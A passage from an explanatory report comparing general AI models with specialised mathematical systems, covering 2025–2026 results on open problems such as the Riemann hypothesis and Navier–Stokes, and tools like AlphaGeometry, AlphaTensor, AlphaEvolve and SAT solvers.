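Every problem on PutnamBench has a known solution, which a model may have seen in training. A proof of an open problem is better evidence of ability because the model had no solution to see. By this measure, general models are far ahead. In 2026 they proved the Riemann hypothesis and settled hundreds of other questions. Specialised systems proved some less famous conjectures and wrote formal proofs of theorems that people had already proved.

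Open problems are a poor way to compare systems, though, because each company chooses its own problems and may not say how many it failed to solve, how much computing it used or how much its staff helped. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it trained the model behind its largest results mainly on mathematics.

| Date | Result | System | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | A version of Erdős problem 124 | Aristotle | Specialised |
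| Early 2026 | Fel's conjecture and the Chen–Gendron conjecture | AxiomProver | Specialised |
| Early 2026 | Formal proofs of known sphere-packing theorems | Gauss | Specialised |
| May 2026 | Unit distance problem | Unreleased OpenAI model | General |
| August 2026 | Ten results in several fields | Early version of GPT-6 Astra | General |
| September 2026 | Navier–Stokes problem | Unreleased OpenAI model | Not disclosed |
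| October 2026 | 372 problems, some only in part | Unreleased OpenAI model | Not disclosed |
| November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | Claude, with Levent Alpöge | General |
| November 2026 | VP ≠ VNP | Models from Anthropic and OpenAI | Unclear |

### What the specialists solved

AxiomProver's best-known new results date from early 2026. The mathematicians Dawei Chen and Quentin Gendron needed a formula from number theory to complete an argument in algebraic geometry. They couldn't prove the formula, so they published it as a conjecture, which AxiomProver proved. It also proved Fel's conjecture, which is about sets of whole numbers such as those you can make by adding 3s and 5s. Experts in these areas wanted both results, though few other mathematicians would have heard of the problems. Peer-reviewed journals have since accepted some of the company's proofs, according to Axios.

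Harmonic's Aristotle became known for its work on the problems of Paul Erdős. He left more than a thousand, ranging from easy problems that had been overlooked to famous challenges. In November 2025 Aristotle proved a version of problem 124 in about six hours, starting from a statement in Lean. That version turned out to be easier than the one Erdős had in mind. In January 2026 the general model GPT-5.2 supplied the argument for a solution of problem 728, and Aristotle translated it into Lean.

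Gauss, built by the start-up Math Inc., mainly translates known mathematics into Lean. In early 2026 it finished a formal proof that people had planned and begun of Maryna Viazovska's theorem on the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. It then completed a formal proof of the corresponding theorem in 24 dimensions. Viazovska had won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, largely for her work on sphere packing. The formalisations were difficult, but they confirmed theorems that mathematicians already accepted. General systems have since taken on larger formalisations, such as Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

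### First Proof

In February 2026 a group of mathematicians that included the Fields medallist Martin Hairer released First Proof, a set of ten questions from their own research. They had already solved all ten, so the problems weren't strictly open, but they had not published the answers and kept them encrypted for about a week. No company could choose the questions or find the solutions online, and everyone knew how many problems there were.

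OpenAI tried an unreleased model with some human supervision. The company first thought that six of the model's proofs were probably correct, then conceded that one was wrong. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, solved six according to most of the experts who assessed its answers. Aletheia combined a general model with a scaffold for mathematics, much like the systems that did well on the Putnam problems. Ten questions are too few to rank the two companies, but the results show that general models could already solve some research problems whose solutions weren't in their training data.

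### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Points on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős improved on this by rescaling the grid. In a grid with spacing 1, for example, each point away from the edge has 16 others at distance √65, because 65 is both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4². If you shrink the grid until that distance becomes 1, you get about 8n pairs. With the best choice of scale, the number of pairs is about

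$$n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$$

for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved this. For infinitely many n, the model's arrangements have at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. The improvement over Erdős's construction is tiny for any number of points that one could draw, but the ratio between the two counts grows without limit as n increases.

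Erdős's construction relies on the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are integers. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems that have more symmetries and so produce more pairs at the same distance. Algebraic number theorists knew the tools it used to show that suitable systems exist, but had not expected them to matter for a question about points in the plane. Broad training might make such connections easier to find.

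The result is the clearest evidence for general models, because OpenAI describes the model as general-purpose. The company says it did not train the model specifically for mathematics, give it a scaffold for searching through proof strategies or target it at this problem. OpenAI was testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems, but did not say how many. External mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it.

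### Ten results for about $2,000

In August OpenAI published ten more results, which it obtained with an early version of GPT-6 Astra. They include new upper bounds on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space, a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture (about whether certain algebraic objects determine the groups they come from) and solutions to three Erdős problems. These were new theorems, unlike the sphere-packing work by the AI system Gauss.

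According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000, or $200 per solution, at the public prices of its Sol model. People then used the same model to prepare the papers, and the model wrote the Lean versions. OpenAI calls the ten a selection and doesn't give the number of problems tried, so the true cost per success could be much higher.

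GPT-6 Astra is a general model. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, advertises it for programming, web browsing and office work, with examples that include filling in a tax form and searching for an apartment. The early version may have differed from the one released, but OpenAI described it as its next major model, not as a separate system for mathematics.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made a question about them one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. The problem is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. Under the official formulation, a proof of any one of four statements solves it. Flows always stay smooth in two of the statements (A and B), and a flow breaks down in the other two (C and D).

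In September 2026 OpenAI's system proved C and D by constructing a fluid that starts at rest and is driven only by a smooth external force, yet reaches unlimited speed in a finite time. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks, while its total energy stays finite. The construction is difficult because the terms in the equations become enormous near the breakdown and must cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth force.

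OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives an unusually full account of how the company did it:

1. On September 1 staff heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They set groups of agents to work on all the open ones, along with a few other important problems.
2. They gave different groups different versions of each problem. Some groups tried to prove that Navier–Stokes flows stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can break down.
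3. Nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem in about 50 hours. They showed that a fluid without viscosity, governed by the Euler equations, can break down with no external force.
4. Staff decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents over from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler proof, and switched to a newer version of the model when one became available.
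5. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to others.
6. A group of around 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalise and check it in Lean.

People made several decisions that helped to find the proof, although they didn't supply it. They also had a great deal of computing power. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion of the whole effort's 300 billion output tokens. Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at about $6.5 million. OpenAI's own costs for the unreleased model may have been quite different.

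The rumour concerned Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had found a breakdown in the Euler equations with an external force. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method, which OpenAI denied. According to Scientific American, OpenAI says its Euler proof used different means. The magazine also reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely. If the data did help, the result would be weaker evidence of what the model could discover on its own.

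Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that in November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

### The October release

On October 6 OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer examined the release four days later in *On mass-produced math* (2026). They count 722 papers, and Williams counts 706 significant results. The size of the release makes it less likely that OpenAI got lucky with a few unusually easy problems.

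OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems and reported progress on 372, or roughly 9%. It claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 and to have solved special cases of another 27%. The full solutions, around 230, make up about 6% of the problems tried. AlphaProof Nexus solved 2.5% of the Erdős problems it attempted, but the two sets of problems may differ greatly in difficulty.

The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive consumer service. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that this is 1 to 20 million tokens, costing $100 to $1,000. Those figures cover only the successes. If each failure took as much computing as a success, the cost per full solution would be about 17 times as high, or $1,700 to $17,000, which is still far below the cost of the Navier–Stokes proof.

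At release, 42% of the 372 came with complete Lean proofs. The Xena post's higher count of 290 includes code that doesn't state a paper's main theorem, and may also include formal proofs that OpenAI added later. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal for new mathematics.

The release includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is hard to compute an approximation even slightly better than the standard one. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years, and Aaronson (2026) quotes her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse*. She found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, but said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". AlphaProof had trouble inventing even a lemma, but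 if Moshkovitz is right, the model behind this proof did more than combine known techniques.

The amount of human help is harder to judge than for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results. At least one important result, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not come from the standard procedure, so it probably took much more than three hours of computing.

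### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function is closely connected to how the prime numbers are spaced. Its *nontrivial zeros* are the complex numbers with real parts between 0 and 1 at which the function equals zero. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that all of these real parts are exactly ½. The further the real parts are from ½, the more the number of primes below x can differ from its predicted value.

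OpenAI's October result showed that no zero has a real part above 7/8. This was a major advance, because earlier proofs had excluded only a thin region that narrows as the imaginary part grows. The result limits the error in the prime count to roughly x^(7/8), while the full hypothesis would limit it to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10¹⁶, those limits are 10¹⁴ and 10⁸, ignoring factors that grow more slowly.

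In August, Claude was asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but it found a new result about the zeros of the zeta function. Two Anthropic mathematicians, including Alpöge, checked the work. That month Alpöge also announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which would settle an old question in geometry. The accompanying paper was written using Claude, and a geometer quoted in Quanta Magazine called it "so poorly written".

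On November 20 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. It also covers the generalised hypothesis, which extends the claim to a family of related functions. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams thinks is probably more than people have ever written in the language. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers the next day. The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib then declared "full confidence" in it, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. There is no paper for people to read, and Alpöge said one would be about 60,000 pages long.

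The starting point was an argument by Sergei Stepanov for an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in which polynomials play the role of whole numbers. The analogue comes down to counting the points on a curve. Stepanov's method builds an auxiliary function that equals zero at each of the N points, and does so with *multiplicity* m, meaning that its first m − 1 derivatives are zero there too. A function of degree D has at most D zeros, counted with multiplicity, so

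$$N m \le D, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad N \le D/m$$

A high multiplicity gives a tight limit on N. The trouble is that whole numbers have no obvious derivatives, and so no obvious multiplicity.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge was trying to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and found the right situation to try them on the real problem. The proof uses a chain of *theta lifts*, a standard construction for turning one highly symmetric function into another, in place of multiplicity. Claude proposed that the chain should have about √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X. Alpöge says this suggestion alone would astonish other mathematicians, and that there were tens like it. Near the end, Claude "far outpaced" Alpöge.

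So a leading number theorist chose the strategy, and Claude supplied many of the ideas that made it work. According to Alpöge's letter, the proof of the generalised hypothesis came on November 16, six weeks after OpenAI's announcement on October 6. That is very fast for such a problem, but the result doesn't show that Claude could have found the proof from the problem statement alone. Claude is a general model, although Alpöge, as an Anthropic employee, may have used a version that isn't available to the public.

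According to Williams, Terence Tao said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. From Alpöge's description, this proof seems to rely mostly on new connections, but mathematicians will need months to work through it.

### VP ≠ VNP

The *determinant* of a square table of numbers is a standard quantity in algebra, and the *permanent* has the same formula with every minus sign changed to a plus. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with n rows, a computer can find the determinant in about n³ steps. If VP ≠ VNP, the number of additions and multiplications needed to find the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of n.

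OpenAI's models had approached this in stages. One of the August results showed that any formula for the permanent, meaning a calculation that can't reuse its intermediate results, must have a size of at least about n⁴/log n. An October result listed by Aaronson showed that writing the permanent as a determinant requires a table with at least about n³ rows. Both limits grow no faster than a power of n, so neither ruled out an efficient method.

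Scott Aaronson reported in a later post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, that Anthropic and then OpenAI released full proofs on November 23, each with a Lean version. Since two companies did this at nearly the same time, the ability probably doesn't depend on one company's secret methods.

### How general were the models?

OpenAI's October announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, attributes the results to an "internal frontier model" and links to the Navier–Stokes page. That page says the model had been in training since August 28, was much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and had done unusually well on OpenAI's benchmarks, "including mathematics". Neither page says how the model was trained.

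There are some hints that the model was general. The benchmarks evidently covered other subjects, and OpenAI says that it is working to release the model and is still testing its internal models on other sciences. A model trained mainly on mathematics would also be an odd successor to GPT-6 Astra. But a general model could have had an enormous amount of mathematical training, perhaps more than any dedicated prover. If this one did, the October results would show that a model can be both general and highly trained in mathematics, but not that training in other subjects helped.

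If OpenAI did train the model mainly on mathematics, the Navier–Stokes and October results would instead count in favour of specialised training backed by a large laboratory's resources. The evidence for general models would then be the unit distance problem, the August results and the work with Claude, which would still be a stronger record than any specialist company's.

The gap doesn't seem to come from spending on individual problems, since Axiom has raised enough money to spend a few hundred or even a few thousand dollars on each. But it lacked a model that could solve such problems at that price. Training one costs far more, which gives the large laboratories the advantage.

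### What the specialists have done since October

No specialist appears to have matched the laboratories' autumn results. Neither Harmonic nor Math Inc. seems to have announced a new theorem of comparable importance. Axiom's most prominent recent work, on the classification of finite simple groups and lean-eval's problems, consists mainly of formal proofs of known mathematics. These are major achievements in formalisation, but they don't test whether AxiomProver can find a proof that nobody has thought of.

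This may partly reflect the companies' aims, since much of their business is verifying proofs. The laboratories' unreadable proofs might even increase demand for verification, but the laboratories have done much of their own checking so far. GPT-6 Astra formalised the Navier–Stokes proof, and Alpöge and Claude wrote the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

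## In which parts of mathematics do narrow tools still have an advantage?

General models lead on open problems and have caught up with specialists on most Lean benchmarks. If narrow tools still lead anywhere, it should be in the parts of mathematics most like chess, where a problem has a compact encoding, a program can score any answer exactly with little computation, and developers can generate unlimited examples. Olympiad geometry and the search for faster ways to multiply matrices both meet these conditions. Narrow systems were once far ahead in both, but their remaining advantages are mostly speed and the ability to rule out every case.

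### Olympiad geometry

Many geometry proofs need a point that the problem doesn't mention. Suppose a triangle ABC has AB = AC, and you want to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. If you add D, the midpoint of BC, then triangles ABD and ACD have three pairs of equal sides, and the result follows.

AlphaGeometry combines a symbolic engine with a language model. The engine applies fixed rules of geometry and algebra until it has derived every fact it can. If the goal isn't among them, the language model proposes an extra point, and the engine runs again on the figure with that point added.

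Few geometry proofs exist in a form that a computer can check, so Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, generated all of their training data:

1. A program created nearly a billion random sets of premises, each describing a figure.
2. The engine derived every fact it could about each figure.
3. For each fact, the program traced the proof backwards to find which premises it had used.
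4. If the proof used points that weren't needed to state the fact, the program moved them from the problem into the proof. They became examples of extra points that a solver would have to think of.

This produced over 100 million different theorems, about 9% of which needed extra points. The language model trained on all of them, then again on that 9%.

The table shows how many of 30 past Olympiad problems various methods solved.

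| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with extra points from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| Random extra points (2025) | 25 |
| HAGeo, with newer hand-written rules (2025) | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | 30 |

In the original AlphaGeometry experiments, the engine solved 14 problems alone and 25 with the trained language model. But *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) found that adding points at random did as well as AlphaGeometry, and that its own program, HAGeo, which uses no neural network, did better. The engines may not have been equally strong, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the language model. Still, the results suggest that a fast engine can make up for poor guesses by testing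 many of them.

AlphaGeometry's notation could express only 66% of the Olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, raised this to 88%, partly by adding notation for moving points and linear equations between lengths or angles. They also made the engine over 300 times faster and trained the language models on about 300 million theorems. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of the 50 problems from those years, compared with 27 for AlphaGeometry and an average of 40.9 for human gold medallists. Of the eight it missed, six involved inequalities or a variable number of points, which its notation couldn't express.

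The language models in AlphaGeometry 2 didn't have to start out narrow. DeepMind trained some from scratch on geometry and fine-tuned others from Gemini models already trained on mathematics in ordinary language. The two kinds learned slightly different skills, and the system solved more problems when it combined them. Chervonyi and colleagues also found that a vocabulary designed for geometry worked about as well as Gemini's general one.

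In early 2025, "Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2" reported that OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini reasoning model had solved none of its 50 geometry problems. Within months, general models had solved the geometry problem at the 2025 Olympiad in prose, and according to Das, several had full marks in 2026. These two contests contain far fewer than 50 geometry problems, but nothing in their results suggests that general models are still behind.

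A language model can also reach this level with far less geometry training than AlphaGeometry 2 had. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes InternGeometry, an agent built on a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. It solved 44 of the 50 problems after training on 13,000 examples, less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaGeometry 2's total. But it had up to 256 attempts at each problem, so it didn't necessarily take less compute to run.

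Speed is the clearest advantage narrow programs still have. HAGeo runs on ordinary processors and solved the geometry problems from the 2024 and 2025 Olympiads in under 20 seconds each.

In 2024 DeepMind also had a practical reason to use a separate geometry program. Mathlib then lacked concepts such as incircles, which Hubert and colleagues say made it impractical even to state many Olympiad geometry problems in Lean. This advantage of a separate program would shrink as people added the missing concepts to Mathlib.

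### Fast matrix multiplication

Multiplying two 2×2 matrices in the usual way takes 8 multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7 multiplications but more additions. The entries can themselves be matrices, so you can apply the method repeatedly to multiply larger ones. Two 4×4 matrices then take 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

Finding such a method is equivalent to splitting a *tensor*, here a three-dimensional array of numbers, into simple pieces. To multiply matrices A and B, you build a tensor T with one position for every combination of an entry of A, an entry of B and an entry of the answer C. The position holds a 1 if the product of the first two contributes to the third, and a 0 otherwise. For 4×4 matrices, T measures 16 × 16 × 16 and contains 64 ones. A method with R multiplications is a way of writing

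$$T = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \mathbf{u}^{(r)} \otimes \mathbf{v}^{(r)} \otimes \mathbf{w}^{(r)}$$

Each term represents one multiplication. The vector **u** holds the coefficients for combining entries of A, **v** does the same for B, and **w** determines where the product goes in C. One of Strassen's seven terms multiplies a₁₁ + a₂₂ by b₁₁ + b₂₂ and adds the result to c₁₁ and c₂₂, so all three of its vectors are (1, 0, 0, 1).

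Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned this into a single-player game for DeepMind's AlphaTensor. The game starts with T, and on each move AlphaTensor chooses three vectors and subtracts their term from what remains. The game ends when only zeros are left. AlphaTensor loses one point per move, so the best possible score corresponds to the method with the fewest multiplications. If it reaches the move limit first, it loses more points based on an estimate of how many terms it still needs.

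AlphaTensor combines a neural network with tree search, as AlphaZero does. Most interesting versions of the game have over 10¹² possible moves, so the network samples a few of them, as AlphaProof does with tactics. Although splitting a tensor into terms is hard, it is easy to make practice problems by adding up random terms. Fawzi and colleagues trained the network on both these examples and its own games, which worked much better than using either alone.

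AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. An unwanted product that appears twice cancels modulo 2 but not in ordinary arithmetic. For ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor's improvements were for other matrix sizes. For example, it reduced the number of multiplications for a 4×5 matrix times a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76.

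In 2025 DeepMind returned to the problem with AlphaEvolve, a system in which general language models improve an algorithm by editing its code (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). According to Google DeepMind (2025), Gemini models propose the changes, automatic evaluators check the results, and an evolutionary procedure builds on the most promising versions. For matrix multiplication, the program that AlphaEvolve edits searches for tensor decompositions.

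*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for 38 of 54 matrix sizes, improved on it for 14, and fell short for the other two. Its best-known improvement was a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Other researchers soon found a 48-multiplication method that doesn't need complex numbers (*A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, 2025).

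*Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) sets out which numbers each record applies to. When a method is applied repeatedly, the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two n×n matrices grows as a power of n, and the last column of the table gives that power.

| Method for 4×4 matrices | Multiplications | Where it works | Power of n |
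|---|---|---|---|
| Strassen's, applied twice | 49 | Any of these number systems | 2.807 |
| AlphaTensor | 47 | Only where 1 + 1 = 0 | 2.777 |
| AlphaEvolve | 48 | Complex numbers | 2.792 |
| Later version without complex numbers | 48 | Any system that contains ½, such as the rational or real numbers | 2.792 |

AlphaEvolve improved on AlphaTensor for complex numbers but not in arithmetic modulo 2. The later version doesn't help there either, because it requires dividing by 2, which equals 0 modulo 2.

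AlphaEvolve's success is partly due to a general model, Gemini, which wrote the code. But that code was a narrow search program, and AlphaEvolve could improve it only because another program scored every result exactly. Similarly, a general model that wrote its own chess engine would still be using a narrow program to play.

### The exponent

Mathematicians also want to know the *exponent* of matrix multiplication, ω, which is the smallest power of n that any method can approach. It is at least 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. By 2025 theorists had shown that it is below 2.371339, much lower than anything in the table, but their methods are impractical for actual computation. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design a better optimiser for the calculation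 behind that bound.

In October 2026, OpenAI's collection of AI-written proofs went much further, with a proof that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25, over the complex numbers. The proof uses the fact that two polynomials can be multiplied with few multiplications of numbers. If they have a and b coefficients, you can evaluate both at a + b − 1 points, multiply the values at each point, and reconstruct the product from the results. The proof converts many of these polynomial multiplications into matrix multiplications.

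*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) extended the bound to every field (a number system in which you can divide by anything except zero). It also showed that no combination of the proof's ingredients can give a smaller bound. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave a more elementary proof that constructs the method explicitly.

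On November 24 OpenAI released a proof that no method can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4 over every field. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the proof is by contradiction. If a faster method existed, certain networks could be compressed repeatedly until they fell below a limit that the proof establishes separately. In *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), Go Check Yourself reports that it independently rebuilt the Lean version of the proof and that two different checkers accepted it.

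AlphaTensor's game could not have produced this second proof, because a limit on ω has to cover every method and every size of matrix, and each finished game gives only one method for one size. The same collection covers hundreds of unrelated problems, so OpenAI's model wasn't built for matrices.

The theorem hasn't made narrow search obsolete, because it concerns how costs grow for enormous matrices and, as Maier notes, would not change practical computing. For small matrices, researchers still use specialised search. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026) collects methods that use 23 multiplications instead of the usual 27. More than half came from a numerical optimiser. Others came from random walks between correct methods, which use steps called *flips*. If two terms share a factor, a flip rewrites them:

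$$\mathbf{a}\otimes\mathbf{b}\otimes\mathbf{c} + \mathbf{a}\otimes\mathbf{b}'\otimes\mathbf{c}' = \mathbf{a}\otimes(\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{b}')\otimes\mathbf{c} + \mathbf{a}\otimes\mathbf{b}'\otimes(\mathbf{c}'-\mathbf{c})$$

The two sides are equal, so the new method is also correct and has the same number of multiplications. Sometimes a flip lets the program merge two terms or remove one. If the walk gets stuck, the program can add a term and try to remove it later. None of this requires a language model, and each step takes very little computing.

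The practical gains from a record can be small. Dumas and colleagues reduced the additions and other simple operations in the 48-multiplication method from 315 to 204, then found versions that need fewer operations when the method is applied repeatedly. Judging by the largest terms in their operation-count formulas, the best of these needs fewer operations than a comparable version of Strassen's method only for matrices with more than about 4,500 rows.

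### Models trained for a single problem

Some researchers train a small transformer for just one mathematical problem. Charton, Ellenberg and colleagues (2024), in *PatternBoost*, do this for *extremal* problems, which ask for the largest or smallest object with some property. For example, the task might be to draw as many lines as possible between 20 points without forming a triangle. PatternBoost alternates between two phases:

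1. An ordinary search program produces many constructions by making small improvements, and keeps the best.
2. A transformer trains on the best constructions and generates new ones in the same style. The search program uses these as its next starting points.

The transformer in PatternBoost needs no human examples, and it doesn't have to get every detail right because the search program repairs its suggestions. PatternBoost found a counterexample to a conjecture that had been open for 30 years and the best known solutions to several other problems. Charton and colleagues say that its performance varies from problem to problem.

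Another group trained transformers to find *Lyapunov functions*, which prove that a system is stable. Imagine a spring with friction, where x is the spring's displacement and y its velocity. In suitable units, x changes at the rate y, and y changes at the rate −x − y. The function V = x² + y² is zero at rest and positive everywhere else, and it changes at the rate

$$2x\cdot y + 2y\cdot(-x-y) = -2y^2 \le 0$$

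A spring's Lyapunov function, V, can never increase, so a spring that starts near rest stays near rest. Aleksandr Lyapunov showed in 1892 that finding such a function is enough to prove stability, but *Global Lyapunov functions* (2024) notes that systematic ways of finding one exist only for a few special cases. Its model found some Lyapunov functions, including a non-polynomial one for a system of polynomial equations.

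This problem is also much easier in reverse, because you can choose V first and then write down a system that always moves in a direction in which V falls. Similarly, AlphaGeometry's and AlphaTensor's synthetic examples come from programs that start with a solution and work out which problem it solves. This shortcut doesn't work in most of mathematics, because you can derive endless true statements from a set of axioms, but few of them will resemble the theorems people want to prove.

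Classical algorithms are among the main alternatives to the transformers. *A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery* (2026) points out that transformers search locally, so they aren't guaranteed to find the best function. Its method uses *branch and bound*, which divides the possible formulas into groups and discards a group once it can show that no formula in the group is better than the best one found so far.

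Both transformer projects date from 2024, so their results aren't evidence that narrow tools outperform the general models of 2026. General models have since done well at similar work. OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture on unit distances, an extremal problem. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* reports that DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on over 50 open problems in analysis, combinatorics, number theory and geometry. AlphaEvolve needs a new scoring program for each problem, but not a newly trained model.

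### Solvers that can rule out every case

The oldest narrow tools, which contain no neural network, have the most secure advantage. A *SAT solver* takes a list of conditions on true-or-false variables and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist.

In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a SAT solver to find out whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. They gave each number a variable, which is true if the number is red. The triple 3, 4, 5 then gives two conditions: at least one of the three is red, and at least one isn't. The solver found a colouring for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 and proved that there is none for the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

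The number of ways to colour 7,825 numbers has over 2,300 digits, so no program could try them one by one. When a SAT solver finds that a few choices lead to a contradiction, it records a new condition that rules out every colouring containing those choices. Even so, the proof took up about 200 terabytes. A general model couldn't write out a proof of that length, but it could write the conditions and run the solver.

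*First-order provers* handle statements about "all" or "some" objects of a given kind. They typically assume that the goal is false and derive consequences until they reach a contradiction. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, by searching through equations in this way.

*Computer algebra* systems manipulate formulas exactly. In geometry they turn each condition into an equation between coordinates. Lines AB and CD are perpendicular, for example, when

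$$(x_B-x_A)(x_D-x_C)+(y_B-y_A)(y_D-y_C)=0$$

Two algebraic techniques, Wu's method and Gröbner bases, can in principle decide all 30 Olympiad problems in AlphaGeometry's test, but in practice they can run out of time or memory. Trinh and colleagues allowed 48 hours per problem, and Wu's method solved 10 while Gröbner bases solved 4. Neither technique produces a proof that people can follow.

But Wu's method can succeed where a step-by-step search fails. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024) found that the method needed remarkably little computing. Adding it to AlphaGeometry's engine, without a language model, raised the engine's score from 14 to 21. Adding it to the full AlphaGeometry system raised the system's score from 25 to 27.

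General models can now call all of these tools, so the comparison is often between a general model with the tools and one without them. A combined score can overstate the model's contribution. In an early example, GPT-4 solved none of the 30 geometry problems alone and 15 with AlphaGeometry's engine, but the engine had solved 14 without it. Current general models contribute far more than GPT-4 did, including choosing which tool to use and how to encode the problem for it.

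That choice matters because a solver can only work on the problem it is given. For the proof about red and blue numbers, people first had to see that a question about squares could be written as a list of true-or-false conditions. The proof also covers only two colours, and for three, someone would have to write a new encoding and run a much larger search.

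## Is it worth adding a specialist to a general model, and what does each cost?

A general model can plan a proof and leave the Lean code to a dedicated prover. AlphaProof Nexus worked this way. Gemini could solve the same problems without AlphaProof, but sometimes at a higher cost. Adding a specialist could therefore be worthwhile if the pair solves more problems or solves the same ones for less money.

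### From Hilbert to Goedel-Architect

Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Hilbert*, describe an early system of this kind. A dedicated prover first makes four attempts at the theorem. If they fail, Google's Gemini 2.5 writes a prose proof and turns it into a Lean sketch. Hilbert then deals with each unproved step in the sketch:

1. The dedicated prover makes four attempts, because it is cheaper to run and any proof it finds also shows that the step is true.
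2. If those fail, Gemini judges whether the step is true and correctly stated, and revises the sketch if it isn't.
3. Gemini tries to write a short proof itself, using Lean's error messages.
4. If that fails too, Gemini splits the step into smaller ones and the process starts again.

The table shows the share of miniF2F problems solved with two different provers.

| | Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 billion weights | DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7 billion weights |
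|---|---|---|
| Prover alone, four attempts | 74.6% | 61.3% |
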